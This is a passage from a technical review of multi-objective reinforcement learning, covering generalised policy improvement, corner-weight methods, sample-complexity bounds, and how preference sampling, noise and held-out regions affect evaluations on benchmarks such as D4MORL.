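Yang and colleagues had earlier proved that, for linear preferences, repeating their update exactly converges to optimal utility at every preference. The update for one preference can draw on good behaviour found under any other. The exact update requires an infeasible search over all preferences, so the algorithm approximates it. They also found the network hard to optimise, because the many separate solutions make the training loss far from smooth. They therefore train the network to predict whole return vectors first, then gradually shift to predicting utility.

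### Combining stored policies

A system with several stored policies doesn't have to follow just one of them for the whole task. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) studied agents whose reward is a weighted sum of features of the environment. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature it collects. If the features are the rewards on each objective, these totals form a return vector. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) used this correspondence to connect research on successor features with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which had mostly developed separately.

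When the weights change, the agent can rescore every stored policy without running it again. Generalised policy improvement does this at every step. For each available action and each stored policy, the agent looks up the return vector it expects from taking that action and then following that policy. It scores these vectors with the new weights and takes the action whose vector scores highest. With exact values, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, and it can do better by following different policies in different parts of the environment.

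Barreto and colleagues bound its loss at a new weight vector p:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × distance from p to the nearest trained vector + ε )

γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the length of the largest one-step reward vector, and ε is the largest error in the stored value estimates. When ε is zero, this follows from the transfer bound. No return vector can be longer than φ_max/(1 − γ), so two of them can differ by at most twice that.

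This general bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and φ_max = 1, utility can't exceed 100. If the nearest trained vector differs by 0.05 in each of two weights, it is about 0.07 away, and the bound is about 14. Estimation errors of 0.01 add 2 to the bound, because the formula multiplies them by 200.

Results can be much better than the bound. Alegre and colleagues tested their 2022 method on Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. The agent recovered every policy in the convex coverage set by combining only three stored policies.

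Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four of twelve targets. The task input was a vector with a 1 for the current target and 0 for the others, so the eight test targets were vertices outside the trained range. At that distance the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, but performance on the test targets still improved as the agent trained on the other four. A likely reason is that the features measured distance to each target, so moving towards one target also brings the arm closer to its neighbours.

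### Corner weights

Some untrained preferences are much more informative than others. Suppose a developer has trained only at the two vertices and knows only policies A and C. At w = 0.1, the better of them scores 9.1 and the convexity ceiling is 10, so an unknown policy could add at most 0.9. At w = 0.5, A and C both score 5.5 and the ceiling is still 10, so an unknown policy could add up to 4.5. The optimal score there is actually 7, achieved by policy B, which the developer has not found.

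The point w = 0.5 is a corner weight, a preference where the best known policy changes. The vertices of the simplex are also corner weights. Alegre and colleagues (2022) rely on a theorem, proved by Cheng in 1988, that the largest loss from using only the known policies always occurs at a corner weight. This again follows from convexity. Between two neighbouring corners, the best known utility is a straight line, so subtracting it from the convex curve U leaves a convex curve, which is highest at one of its ends.

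Optimistic linear support is an algorithm that uses this fact to build a convex coverage set. It trains at the vertices first, then repeatedly trains at the corner with the largest gap between the ceiling and the best known utility. On the running example it goes as follows:

| Trained at w | Policies found | Corners left to check | Best known utility there | Ceiling there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
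| 0 and 1 | C and A | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | B | 1/3 and 2/3 | 7 | 8 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | Nothing better | None | – | – |

After five training runs, the developer knows that no linear user anywhere on the simplex can do better than A, B and C allow. A grid alone can't guarantee this, however good the scores at its points.

Corner weights are good test points for the same reason. When an agent trained near the two vertices is tested at w = 0.5, a score of 5.5 is no better than that of a table containing A and C, while a score of 7 shows that the agent has a behaviour the table lacks.

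Corners reveal missing policies, but they can fail to reveal wrong choices between policies the agent already has. B and C tie at w = 1/3, so an agent that picks the wrong one for a neighbouring region loses nothing at that corner. To catch wrong choices, the evaluator also needs test preferences well inside each region.

### An inequality that every optimal agent satisfies

The evaluator can also check an agent for errors without knowing the optimum. If v_p is optimal at p and v_q is optimal at q, then p · v_p ≥ p · v_q and q · v_q ≥ q · v_p. Adding the two and rearranging gives:

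(p − q) · (v_p − v_q) ≥ 0

The swapped agent plays C where A is best and A where C is best. Between w = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the weights differ by (0.8, −0.8) and the agent's returns by (−9, 9), so the dot product is −14.4. If the returns are exact, any negative value proves that the agent is suboptimal at one or both of the two preferences. The regrets at the two preferences must also add up to at least the size of that value, here 14.4. The swapped agent's regret is 7.2 at each, so its total equals this minimum. If the returns are estimated, a small negative value may just be noise.

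An agent can satisfy the inequality without being good. The constant agent always gets exactly zero, which is enough to pass, and an agent that returns (w, 1 − w) always passes while delivering almost no utility.

With two objectives, the inequality means that raising w can't reduce the first return relative to the second. If neither return vector dominates the other, the first return can't fall and the second can't rise.

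With three or more objectives, a return can fall when its own weight rises, as in the earlier case of the walking robot. Suppose it can run, with returns of (8, 8, 1) for speed, distance and energy saving, or walk slowly, with returns of (4, 4, 9). At weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0), running scores 8 and walking scores 4. At (0.4, 0, 0.6), running scores 3.8 and walking scores 7. A perfect agent therefore switches to walking, and its speed return halves. The inequality still holds:

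0.1 × (−4) + (−0.7) × (−4) + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2

The speed term is negative, but the other two outweigh it.

An evaluator can avoid this complication by raising one weight while keeping the ratios between the others fixed. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change the best policy, so this is equivalent to increasing one weight and leaving the rest unchanged. Only one term of the inequality is then non-zero, so an optimal agent's return on that objective can't fall. A return that falls as the weight rises is therefore a fault, whereas a low rank correlation over scattered preferences may not be.

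### How much data a guarantee for every preference needs

These results assume that someone can find optimal policies at the trained preferences. A separate question is how much data a learner needs before it can promise a good policy at every preference. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, answered it for environments with finitely many states and actions. The learner may ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state. It then has to supply, with no further sampling, a policy within ε of the optimum for whatever preference a user names. The required number of simulator queries grows as:

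S × A × H³/ε² × min( S, log(em) )

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of objectives, e the base of natural logarithms, and H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. The formula omits logarithmic factors in the quantities other than m. Wang proved that a learner can achieve this rate and that, up to those factors, no learner can do better in the worst case.

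The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of objectives, m. A direct approach that covers the simplex with a fine net of preferences needs data in proportion to m, so going from 2 objectives to 20 multiplies the requirement by ten. Under the new result, the factor that depends on m grows by a factor of at most 2.4. Similar preferences have similar optimal utilities, so much of the data collected for one can be reused for the other.

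When there are few objectives relative to the number of states, the learner uses a version of the nearest-preference rule. It samples every action in every state equally often and builds a model of the environment. When a user names a preference, the learner replaces the resulting reward function with a close match from a finite list and plans for that match in the model. This replacement adds at most ε/8 to the loss.

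The guarantee is that, with high probability, the dataset is good enough for all preferences at once, including one that an adversary picks after seeing the learner's output. This is much stronger than a high chance of success at each preference separately, which is possible even if every dataset fails at some preference.

The result falls well short of a guarantee for deployed agents. Wang assumes known rewards between 0 and 1, linear preferences and a simulator that can start from any state, and doesn't count computing time. The constants are also so large that with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, on returns of up to 100, the sample size in the proof exceeds a trillion for each pair of state and action. That many samples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so the result is more useful for showing how the sample size grows than for planning an experiment.

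### When the assumptions fail

With a non-linear utility, a policy that is optimal at the closest linear preference can be a very poor choice. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). For linear users, the first action is best when the first objective's weight w is above 0.5, and the second is best when it is below, so a table of those two actions contains an optimal action for every linear user. A user who cares only about the worse-off objective gets 0 from either. The third action, which the table lacks, would give that user 1 per step, and choosing between the first two at random with equal probability would average 1.5 per step on each objective.

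We can still use the linear theory to find the best score for this user, because Park and colleagues prove that it equals the minimum of U, which is 1.5 at w = 0.5. But the two policies that score 0 are also optimal at w = 0.5, so knowing this weight isn't enough to choose the best policy. More generally, Hayes and colleagues explain that finding the best policy for every utility function that increases with the returns can require the whole Pareto front, not just a convex coverage set.

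Approximate training weakens the guarantees more gradually. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every training run ends within ε of the optimum, then at every preference, the best policy in the set produced by its corner-weight algorithm is also within ε of the optimum.

The convexity ceiling is more fragile because it holds only if the trained utilities are optimal. If training at both vertices reached only 6 instead of 10, the calculated ceiling at w = 0.5 would be 6, below the 7 that B achieves, and a search guided by that ceiling could miss B. When Alegre and colleagues (2023) limited each training run in Deep Sea Treasure to 4,000 steps, their 2022 method, which relies on the ceiling, kept adding suboptimal policies and selecting the wrong preferences to train on next. Their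 newer method ranks corners by the improvement that generalised policy improvement can already guarantee there, and it quickly brought the maximum utility loss close to zero.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) still uses the ceiling with deep learning, ranking corner weights by their distance from an assumed upper bound. When neural networks are trained, ε is rarely known, because measuring the shortfall requires the optimal policy or a good estimate of its utility.

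## Tests inside the training range: grids and random draws

Because no error bound is known for a neural network, a developer has to test the policy on a sample of preference vectors. Most evaluators take that sample from the range the policy trained on. The score depends on how they choose the vectors, how many they use and how noisy each measurement is.

### Grids, uniform draws and Dirichlet draws

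The simplest choice is an evenly spaced grid. With two objectives, steps of 0.1 give eleven vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A grid includes the vertices, and anyone can reproduce it. If the agent fails over an unbroken stretch of weights at least 0.05 long, a grid of 21 vectors in steps of 0.05 will include a vector in that stretch. But a grid can coincide with the training vectors. He and colleagues trained their language models on vectors in steps of 0.1, so a test grid with the same steps would have contained nothing unseen. They instead drew four sets of test vectors at random from the whole simplex.

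Grids grow quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. In the ten-objective grid, every vector except the one that weights each objective at 0.1 represents a user who ignores at least one objective.

With uniform random draws, the number of draws needed to find a failing region depends on the region's share of the simplex, not on the number of objectives. If the agent fails on 5% of the simplex, thirty draws all miss the region with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Reducing that probability to below 5% takes 59 draws, or 299 if the agent fails on only 1% of the simplex.

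Uniform draws rarely test preferences near a vertex. With m objectives, the chance that some objective gets over 90% of the weight is m × 0.1^(m−1). That is 20% for two objectives, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. With five objectives, an evaluator therefore needs about 2,000 draws to expect one such draw. With ten objectives, the largest weight in a draw averages only 0.29.

A Dirichlet distribution lets the evaluator choose how often extreme preferences come up. In its symmetric form, the probability density at a preference vector p is proportional to:

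p₁^(α−1) × p₂^(α−1) × … × p_m^(α−1)

When the concentration parameter α is 1, the draws are uniform. A smaller α puts more of them near the edges and vertices, and a larger α puts more of them near equal weights. The table shows the effect on the running example. The correct agent plays the best policy everywhere, the constant agent always plays B, and the swapped agent exchanges A and C.

| Concentration α | Tests with w between 1/3 and 2/3 | Correct agent delivers | Constant agent delivers | Swapped agent delivers |
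|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 8.53 | 7 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 33% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 71% | 7.18 | 7 | 5.95 |

The agents are the same in every row, but the correct agent's lead over the constant one shrinks from 1.53 to 0.18. An expected utility is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the distribution used to compute it.

### Published protocols

Much of the evidence on robot control comes from D4MORL, a benchmark for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded behaviour. Zhu, Dang and Grover introduced it in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, with six simulated robot tasks. In November 2026, Yang, Sun and colleagues (a different group from the Yang and colleagues of 2019) made it their main benchmark in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the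 same data with fewer test vectors in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. *One Policy, Many Styles*, the October 2026 humanoid study by Huang, Chen and colleagues, used random draws.

| Study | Objectives | Test vectors | Episodes per vector | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 501, evenly spaced | 5 | 3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 325, evenly spaced | 5 | 3 |
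| Lin and colleagues | 2 | 101, evenly spaced | 5 | 3 |
| de las Heras Molins and colleagues | 3 | 30, evenly spaced | 4 to 2,048 | best of 30 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | 50 draws from Dirichlet(0.5), plus 75 along straight lines | 3 repeats of a batch | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2019 dialogue task | 2 | 5,000 uniform draws | 1 | 5 |

The counts are easier to compare as step sizes. D4MORL's 501 vectors are 0.002 apart, and its 325 vectors correspond to steps of 1/24. (An appendix gives 351, which would mean steps of 1/25.) With three objectives, thirty vectors are about as dense as a grid with steps of 1/6, which has 28 vectors.

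Which method scores higher can depend on such details. On the expert data for the four-legged Ant robot, Zhu and colleagues reported a hypervolume of 6.41 million for their best method. Lin and colleagues measured 6.08 million for the same method and 6.16 million for their own, so their method beats the rerun but not the original figure. They attribute the discrepancies to slight differences in protocol. One possible cause is the number of preference vectors. Lin and colleagues used 101, all of which are also on the original study's 501-vector grid, and adding vectors can never lower hypervolume. Another is that the original study took the median of five episodes, while the later one took the mean.

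Lin and colleagues also let their policy play 30 episodes under each test preference before scoring it, to tune one internal weight that controls how closely the policy imitates the recorded data. Their result therefore measures performance after a short adaptation to each preference, so it is questionable whether the test preferences were unseen.

### How D4MORL chooses its preferences

D4MORL was built from a set of trained policies for each robot, about 70 for Ant and 2,445 for the hardest task. Each episode began with a sampled preference and a stored policy picked to match it, which then ran for up to 500 steps. In the "expert" data the policy acted normally, and in the "amateur" data many of its actions were randomly perturbed. Repeating this 50,000 times for each combination of task, data quality and preference distribution produced 1.8 million episodes.

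The matching rule is questionable for linear preferences because it picks the policy whose returns have the proportions closest to the weights. In the running example, policy D returns (8, 4), a ratio of 0.67 to 0.33, and A returns (10, 1), a ratio of 0.91 to 0.09. The rule would match a user with w = 0.75 to D, which scores 7, although A scores 7.75, so an agent that copied such data perfectly would still lose utility.

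Zhu and colleagues again read weights as proportions when they exclude preferences they call "not achievable" from the benchmark. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns separate rewards for running and for jumping. They exclude the preference for 100% running and 0% jumping because the robot can't run without leaving the floor. They also say they want data in which objectives compete, not data that focuses on one objective. There is also a practical reason to exclude these preferences, since the stored policies can't demonstrate a trade-off that none of them achieves.

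But a linear user who puts all the weight on running wants the fastest runner and doesn't mind how much it jumps, and some policy is always best for them. The exclusion removes users near a vertex, where an agent that ignores its input has its highest regret.

Failures there are also hard to see in the published results. The 501 test vectors span the whole range from 0 to 1, but hypervolume ignores dominated responses, and the plots colour a dominated response as a failure only if the preference counts as achievable. An agent could therefore respond badly to every excluded preference without changing the hypervolume or the failures shown in the plots.

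D4MORL also varies the spread of its training preferences. Its high-entropy data draws them uniformly from the achievable range. The main text describes the medium-entropy and low-entropy data as Dirichlet draws with large and low concentrations respectively, which would make the low-entropy data more spread out than the medium-entropy data. The formulas in the appendix instead draw a separate concentration for each objective, between 0 and 1,000,000 for medium entropy and between a third and two thirds of 1,000,000 for low entropy.

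At values that large, a Dirichlet draw barely differs from the concentrations divided by their sum. With two objectives, the low-entropy weights therefore stay almost entirely between 1/3 and 2/3. The medium-entropy weights cover the whole range, but half of them fall in that middle third. With the low-entropy weights, the matching rule in the running example would pick only B and D, so a test at w = 0.9, where A is best, would be an extrapolation test.

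Zhu and colleagues compared the three distributions on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that trades speed against energy. With amateur data, their transformer-based agent reached a hypervolume of 5.69 million after high-entropy training, 5.68 million after medium and 4.86 million after low. A simpler network reached 5.77 million after high- and medium-entropy training and 4.80 million after low. Thinner coverage near the vertices did no visible harm, but leaving them out reduced hypervolume by 15% to 17%. After low-entropy training, both agents still exceeded the data's own hypervolume of 4.21 million, which suggests that they extended the front slightly beyond the data. These results cover only one robot and one metric. Yuan and colleagues later built their Shattered and Narrow datasets from the same benchmark to test missing regions more systematically. *Which Preferences to Train On?*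 (2026) notes that the training distribution matters for language models too.

### Testing on the training distribution: the humanoid study

Huang and colleagues asked when during training an algorithm should combine the objectives. Their simulated humanoids had to walk at a target speed while following a preference over five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The walking task had a fixed weight that was not part of the preference vector.

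Reward-level aggregation combines the objectives earliest, by adding up their weighted rewards before the agent learns from them. Advantage-level aggregation uses a separate value estimate for each objective to calculate how much better than usual an action was, then combines the results. Loss-level aggregation calculates a separate training loss for each objective, then combines the losses. A fourth method, PCGrad, removes the part of each objective's update that conflicts with another objective's.

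Training drew a new preference for each episode from Dirichlet(0.5), and the main test used 50 draws "matching the training-time preference distribution". This test measures how well the agent learned its training task. It contains few extreme preferences, because a given objective gets over 90% of the weight in only 0.4% of draws. Training included far more of them, since its 1.2 billion steps amount to at least four million episodes of 300 steps, and each objective got over 90% of the weight in roughly 15,000 of those episodes.

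To examine the extremes, the study also tested each weight at 15 evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95, splitting the remaining weight equally among the other four. It measured how much that objective's return rose per unit of weight ("own response") and how much the other returns changed in either direction ("effect on others"). The table gives averages over three training runs in two simulation frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

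| Measure | ProtoMotions, reward-level | ProtoMotions, advantage-level | MimicKit, reward-level | MimicKit, advantage-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.298 |
| Delivered expected utility | 0.763 | 0.568 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Own response | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.510 | 0.485 |
| Effect on others | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.402 | 0.350 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards early gave three times the hypervolume and twice the response. Loss-level aggregation and PCGrad scored close to the advantage-level method. In MimicKit, the hypervolume ranking reversed and the utilities were nearly equal. Only the smaller effect on other objectives appeared in both frameworks. Huang and colleagues say their experiments don't isolate the reason for the different rankings.

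They treat a small effect on other objectives as a sign of precise control, but a correct agent can have a large effect on them. Raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 cuts each of the others from about 0.24 to 0.01, so a user should expect the other returns to fall. In the running example, the correct agent's first return rises by 9 over such a sweep and its second falls by 9. The study's selectivity measure, which divides an objective's own response by the effect on the others, would be 1 for this agent, compared with 2.16 for the advantage-level agent in ProtoMotions.

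Part of that agent's low effect on others comes from weights that barely change its behaviour. Its return on smoothness rose by only about 0.01 over the whole sweep. The direction of change between two points matched the direction of the weights 53% of the time, barely above chance.

The slope measures average 14 slopes over equal steps, so the middle points cancel and only the first and last affect the result. An agent could therefore behave erratically in the middle of the range without changing the own-response measure. The middle points do affect the plots and rank accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the higher weight brings the higher return.

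### The 2019 adaptation test

Seven years earlier, Yang and colleagues had separated two questions that many later evaluations merged, namely whether an agent has learned the right behaviours and whether it uses the right one for a given preference. Their coverage ratio addresses the first. For the second, they used adaptation error:

AE = average over p of | p · v(p) − U(p) | / U(p)

Adaptation error is the average regret as a fraction of the optimum, U(p). On the running example with uniform preferences, the correct agent has an adaptation error of 0, the constant agent 0.11 and the swapped agent 0.46.

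In the fruit-tree task with 64 optimal fruits, their algorithm had a coverage ratio of 0.987 and an adaptation error of 0.006, compared with 0.914 and 0.016 for an earlier conditioned network. In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the older methods had an adaptation error of 139.6. Much of that probably comes from dividing by U(p). Treasure counts as positive and time as negative, so at some weights the optimum is close to zero and a modest loss produces a very large ratio.

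They also tested preferences that the agent had to infer. After training, the agent faced a new task with a single combined reward and no preference vector. With its network fixed, it searched for the input vector that earned the most reward, using a mix of gradient steps and random search. Each hidden preference put all the weight on one objective. With six objectives, a uniform draw puts over 90% of the weight on a single objective only about once in 17,000 draws, so these tests covered preferences that random sampling would almost never include.

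After 15 episodes in the fruit tree, the agent put at least 75% of the weight on the correct nutrient in all six tasks. Results were weaker in Super Mario, where the correct objective had the largest inferred weight in three of five variants after 100 episodes. In the variant that rewarded only defeating enemies, the agent gave that objective a weight of 0.23 and coins 0.39.

An inferred vector can be wrong without reducing the user's utility. In the running example, a hidden preference of w = 1 and an inferred one of w = 0.7 both lead to policy A. The tables of inferred weights therefore don't show how well the agent performed on the hidden tasks. The utility it earned would be a better measure. Lin and colleagues later adapted the search method for their 30-episode tuning.

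### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

A grid spaces the weights evenly, but the behaviour users experience can change unevenly from one weight to the next. In the running example, moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the first return from 1 to 7. The units of the objectives can make these changes far more uneven.

Suppose the second objective changes from kilojoules to joules, so that A, B and C return (10, 1,000), (7, 7,000) and (1, 10,000). C is then best for every w up to 0.998, A is best only above 0.9995, and B is best between these values. On a grid of 501 vectors, C is best at 500, A at one and B at none, so the grid can't be used to check whether the agent has learned B. About one in 670 uniform random draws would land in B's region.

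Differences of this size occur in practice. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used a battle-arena game in which destroying a tower earns 4.53 and gaining experience earns 0.00169, a ratio of nearly 2,700. Experience comes in many small amounts, so the totals probably differ by less. The researchers kept the original magnitudes in training so that existing settings would carry over, and normalised the returns only for some of the metrics.

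A common remedy is to rescale each objective by its lowest and highest observed returns, as Zhu and colleagues do with their training data. If those extremes come from A and C, the borders return to 1/3 and 2/3 whatever the units. But one bad episode can move them again. If the data included a single return of −90 on the second objective, that objective's range would grow from 9 to 100, and A would be the best policy for every w above 0.15.

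Rescaling causes a different problem for agents that also take a target return as input. If the target is the maximum return on every objective, there may be no policy that can reach it. Yuan and colleagues found that such unreachable targets reduce performance, and they instead scale returns relative to what is achievable at similar preferences.

Rescaling also changes what the weights mean, so a paper should say whether a weight of 0.5 applies to raw or rescaled returns. An evaluator who knows roughly at which weights behaviour changes can add test vectors near them, for instance around the corner weights.

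### Three sources of noise

If an evaluator tests S training runs on the same N randomly drawn vectors, with E episodes for each, the variance of the average delivered utility is roughly:

σ²_run / S + σ²_vector / N + σ²_episode / (S × N × E)

σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs, σ_vector is the standard deviation between preferences, and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes at one preference. The formula shows which noise each kind of repetition reduces. The two-objective D4MORL protocol divides the episode variance by 7,515 but the training-run variance by only 3. More episodes would make the average look more stable without showing whether another training run would give the same result.

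Episode noise still matters for metrics that depend on the best results, such as hypervolume, because a lucky estimate at one vector can extend the front. It also matters when an evaluator wants to know which preferences the policy fails on, since five episodes may be too few to judge any one of them.

Sampling preference vectors adds noise even if every return is exact. In the running example, the correct agent's utility has a standard deviation of 1 across uniform preferences, so an average over 30 draws has a standard error of 0.18. Using the same draws for every agent greatly reduces the noise in comparisons. If a rival scores exactly 0.1 less at every preference, separate sets of 30 draws give a standard error of 0.26 on the difference, which can easily hide it. With shared draws, the measured difference is exactly 0.1. A fixed grid removes the sampling noise but can still miss what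 happens between its points.

An average over preference vectors can also hide how many of them go badly. Bonin and colleagues therefore report "abandoned preference mass", the share of a preference grid where utility falls below 90% of a baseline's. This share averaged 69% in the settings that relabelling harmed, and mixing the requested preference back in reduced it to 6%. Compared with the correct agent, the constant agent abandons 49% of the range but loses only an eighth of the average utility. However, the threshold depends on where zero lies on the return scale, so adding 10 to every return would lower the 49% to 25% without changing the utility lost at any preference.

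Training takes the most compute to repeat, and three runs are common. In a paired t-test of two methods with three runs each, the average difference must exceed about 2.5 standard deviations of the paired differences to be significant at the 5% level. With 16 runs each, about 0.5 is enough.

Bonin and colleagues used at least 16 paired runs per setting for every comparison that supported a claim. They reported confidence intervals and corrected for testing nine environments at once. To claim that a change had no effect, they required a separate test showing that the difference was small, since failing to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect one. They counted a method as harmful only where the baseline had learned something. Even so, their test of different ways to store experience could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation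 or more.

Huang and colleagues had only three runs per method, but they separated evaluation noise from training noise by averaging three evaluation repeats for each trained policy and then reporting the spread between policies. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 agents per method and selected the best by task performance and return. The best agent's results show what a method can achieve, but they overstate what a developer should expect from one attempt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 lies about two standard deviations above the average.

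In the November 2026 D4MORL study, Yang and colleagues report a median hypervolume gain of 0.98% over 36 comparisons, with each score based on three runs. Any single gain could be noise, and the two published scores for the same method on the Ant data differ by 5%. The record of 30 wins, three ties and three losses is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the size of the gain. However, the comparisons share robots and training data, so they are not 36 independent tests.

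## Tests that remove whole regions of preferences

If training covers a range of preferences evenly, every test vector in that range has close neighbours among the trained ones. To test how a policy behaves in a region it never trained on, an evaluator has to delete that region from the training data. Yuan and colleagues, who presented their method MODULI at ICML 2025, did this with the D4MORL robot data. Yang and colleagues later reused the design to test a newer method, the Foundation Pareto Flow Policy (FP2).

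### Cutting the data

D4MORL has 50,000 recorded episodes (trajectories) for each combination of robot task and data quality, each labelled with a preference vector. Yuan and colleagues sort the trajectories by the first weight in that vector and delete 30% of them in one of two ways.

The Shattered datasets leave out the 5,000 trajectories around each of three equally spaced points in the sorted list. These gaps have training data on both sides, so they test interpolation. The Narrow datasets leave out 7,500 trajectories from each end of the list, which tests extrapolation.

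The 30% is a share of trajectories, not of the preference simplex. Yang and colleagues list the range of weights in each dataset, and some ranges are short. If the trajectories are spread evenly over the range, the cuts have these widths:

| Task | First weight in the full data | Width of each Shattered gap | Width of each Narrow cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.24 to 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
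| Hopper | 0.32 to 0.56 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Walker2d | 0.17 to 0.74 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Swimmer | 0.08 to 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.124 |

These distances are small. In the middle of a Hopper gap, the nearest trained weight is 0.012 away, so by the transfer bound, a policy that is optimal at that weight loses at most 1.2% of the sum of the two objectives' return ranges.

In the running example, gaps of this relative size would not test generalisation. If the gaps run from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.70 to 0.80, the best policies inside them are C, B and A respectively. Each is also best at the edges of its gap, so using the policy for the nearest trained preference loses nothing. The robot tasks have more policies. D4MORL stores about 70 for Ant, so each gap removes the demonstrations of roughly seven. But the remaining neighbours probably behave much like the missing ones, so using the nearest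 trained preference is a demanding baseline, which neither study reports.

The sixth task, Hopper-3obj, adds energy saving to running and jumping. Because trajectories are sorted by the first weight alone, each removed region is a band of the preference triangle containing every mix of the other two weights. No test therefore isolates a gap in the balance between jumping and energy saving. The bands can also differ greatly in width. If preferences were uniform over the whole triangle, the lowest 15% of trajectories would have first weights below 0.08, and the highest 15% would range from 0.61 to 1.

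### How MODULI extends behaviour into a gap

MODULI plans with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a plausible sequence of future states. The preference and a target return guide this process. A second network then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one.

Yuan and colleagues found that this planner, when given a missing preference, tends to produce the behaviour of the closest trained one. They therefore freeze it and train another network, the slider, to predict how the planner's output changes per unit of weight:

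slider(p) ≈ [ planner(p + Δ) − planner(p − Δ) ] / 2Δ

The change Δ is at most 0.001, which keeps the inputs close to trained preferences. At test time, the system finds the nearest trained preference and moves from there to the requested one over ten denoising steps, adding a share of the slider's output at each step. The method therefore extrapolates a slope estimated near trained preferences into a region without data.

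This can work if behaviour changes smoothly with the weight. It would fail in the running example, because the best policy doesn't change around w = 0.25 and the slope there provides no information about B. D4MORL is a favourable case because its matching rule picks stored policies whose returns have the same proportions as the weights. The demonstrated behaviour therefore shifts gradually, even where a linear user's best policy would not.

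The most informative comparison is between MODULI with and without the slider, because the version without it comes close to the nearest-preference baseline. On nine Narrow datasets, the slider raised hypervolume and brought returns closer to their targets in most cases.

### Return deviation

To measure how well an agent serves the held-out preferences, Yuan and colleagues introduced return deviation, which uses only the removed regions:

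RD = average over held-out p of | v(p) − R(p) |²

Here v(p) is the return vector the agent achieves at p, and R(p) is the predicted best return vector at p. R is a network trained on the undominated trajectories in the complete expert data, including those later deleted from the agent's training set. Lower values are better. Unlike hypervolume and sparsity, this metric would detect the swapped agent.

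However, R learns what D4MORL demonstrates at each preference, which may not be what a linear user wants. At w = 0.75, for instance, the matching rule picks D although A is better. An agent that played A would get a deviation of 13, while one that copied D would get 0.

Training R by squared error causes another problem when two answers are equally good. For example, B and C tie at w = 1/3. If the data contained both equally often, R would predict their average, (4, 8.5), and each correct answer would have a deviation of 11.25.

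R can also be inaccurate. One version of MODULI uses the same kind of predictor to scale its target returns. On the amateur data, it did worse than a version that looks up the best returns at nearby preferences. Its hypervolume was 1.94 against 1.98 on Hopper and 4.94 against 5.03 on Walker2d. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors from having few undominated trajectories. The two versions were nearly equal on expert data, which is some support for training R on expert data.

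But expert data can also contain few undominated trajectories. Yang and colleagues count 102 for Ant and 223 for Hopper, both fewer than the 411 in Walker2d's amateur data, where the predictor made errors.

The scale of the published deviations is uncertain, because the formula squares the distance but the values look like plain distances. On Walker2d's expert Shattered data, an imitation-learning baseline has a deviation of 1,720, and Yuan and colleagues describe its returns in the gaps as extremely low. A typical miss of 1,720 would fit that description, since the best policies there earn over 2,000 on at least one objective. If 1,720 is a squared distance, the typical miss is only about 41, which would fit less well.

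### Where hypervolume and return deviation disagree

The main baseline is MORvS(P), a simple network from the D4MORL study that takes the state, the preference and a target return as input. The table compares it with MODULI on expert data. Each task has its own units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Task and cut | Hypervolume, MORvS(P) | Hypervolume, MODULI | Return deviation, MORvS(P) | Return deviation, MODULI |
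|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Shattered | 6.38 | 6.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| HalfCheetah, Shattered | 5.73 | 5.78 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hopper, Shattered | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Swimmer, Shattered | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Walker2d, Shattered | 5.14 | 5.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Hopper-3obj, Shattered | 3.28 | 3.43 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Ant, Narrow | 6.06 | 6.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, Narrow | 5.46 | 5.76 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
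| Hopper, Narrow | 1.98 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
| Swimmer, Narrow | 3.10 | 3.21 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Walker2d, Narrow | 4.85 | 5.10 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
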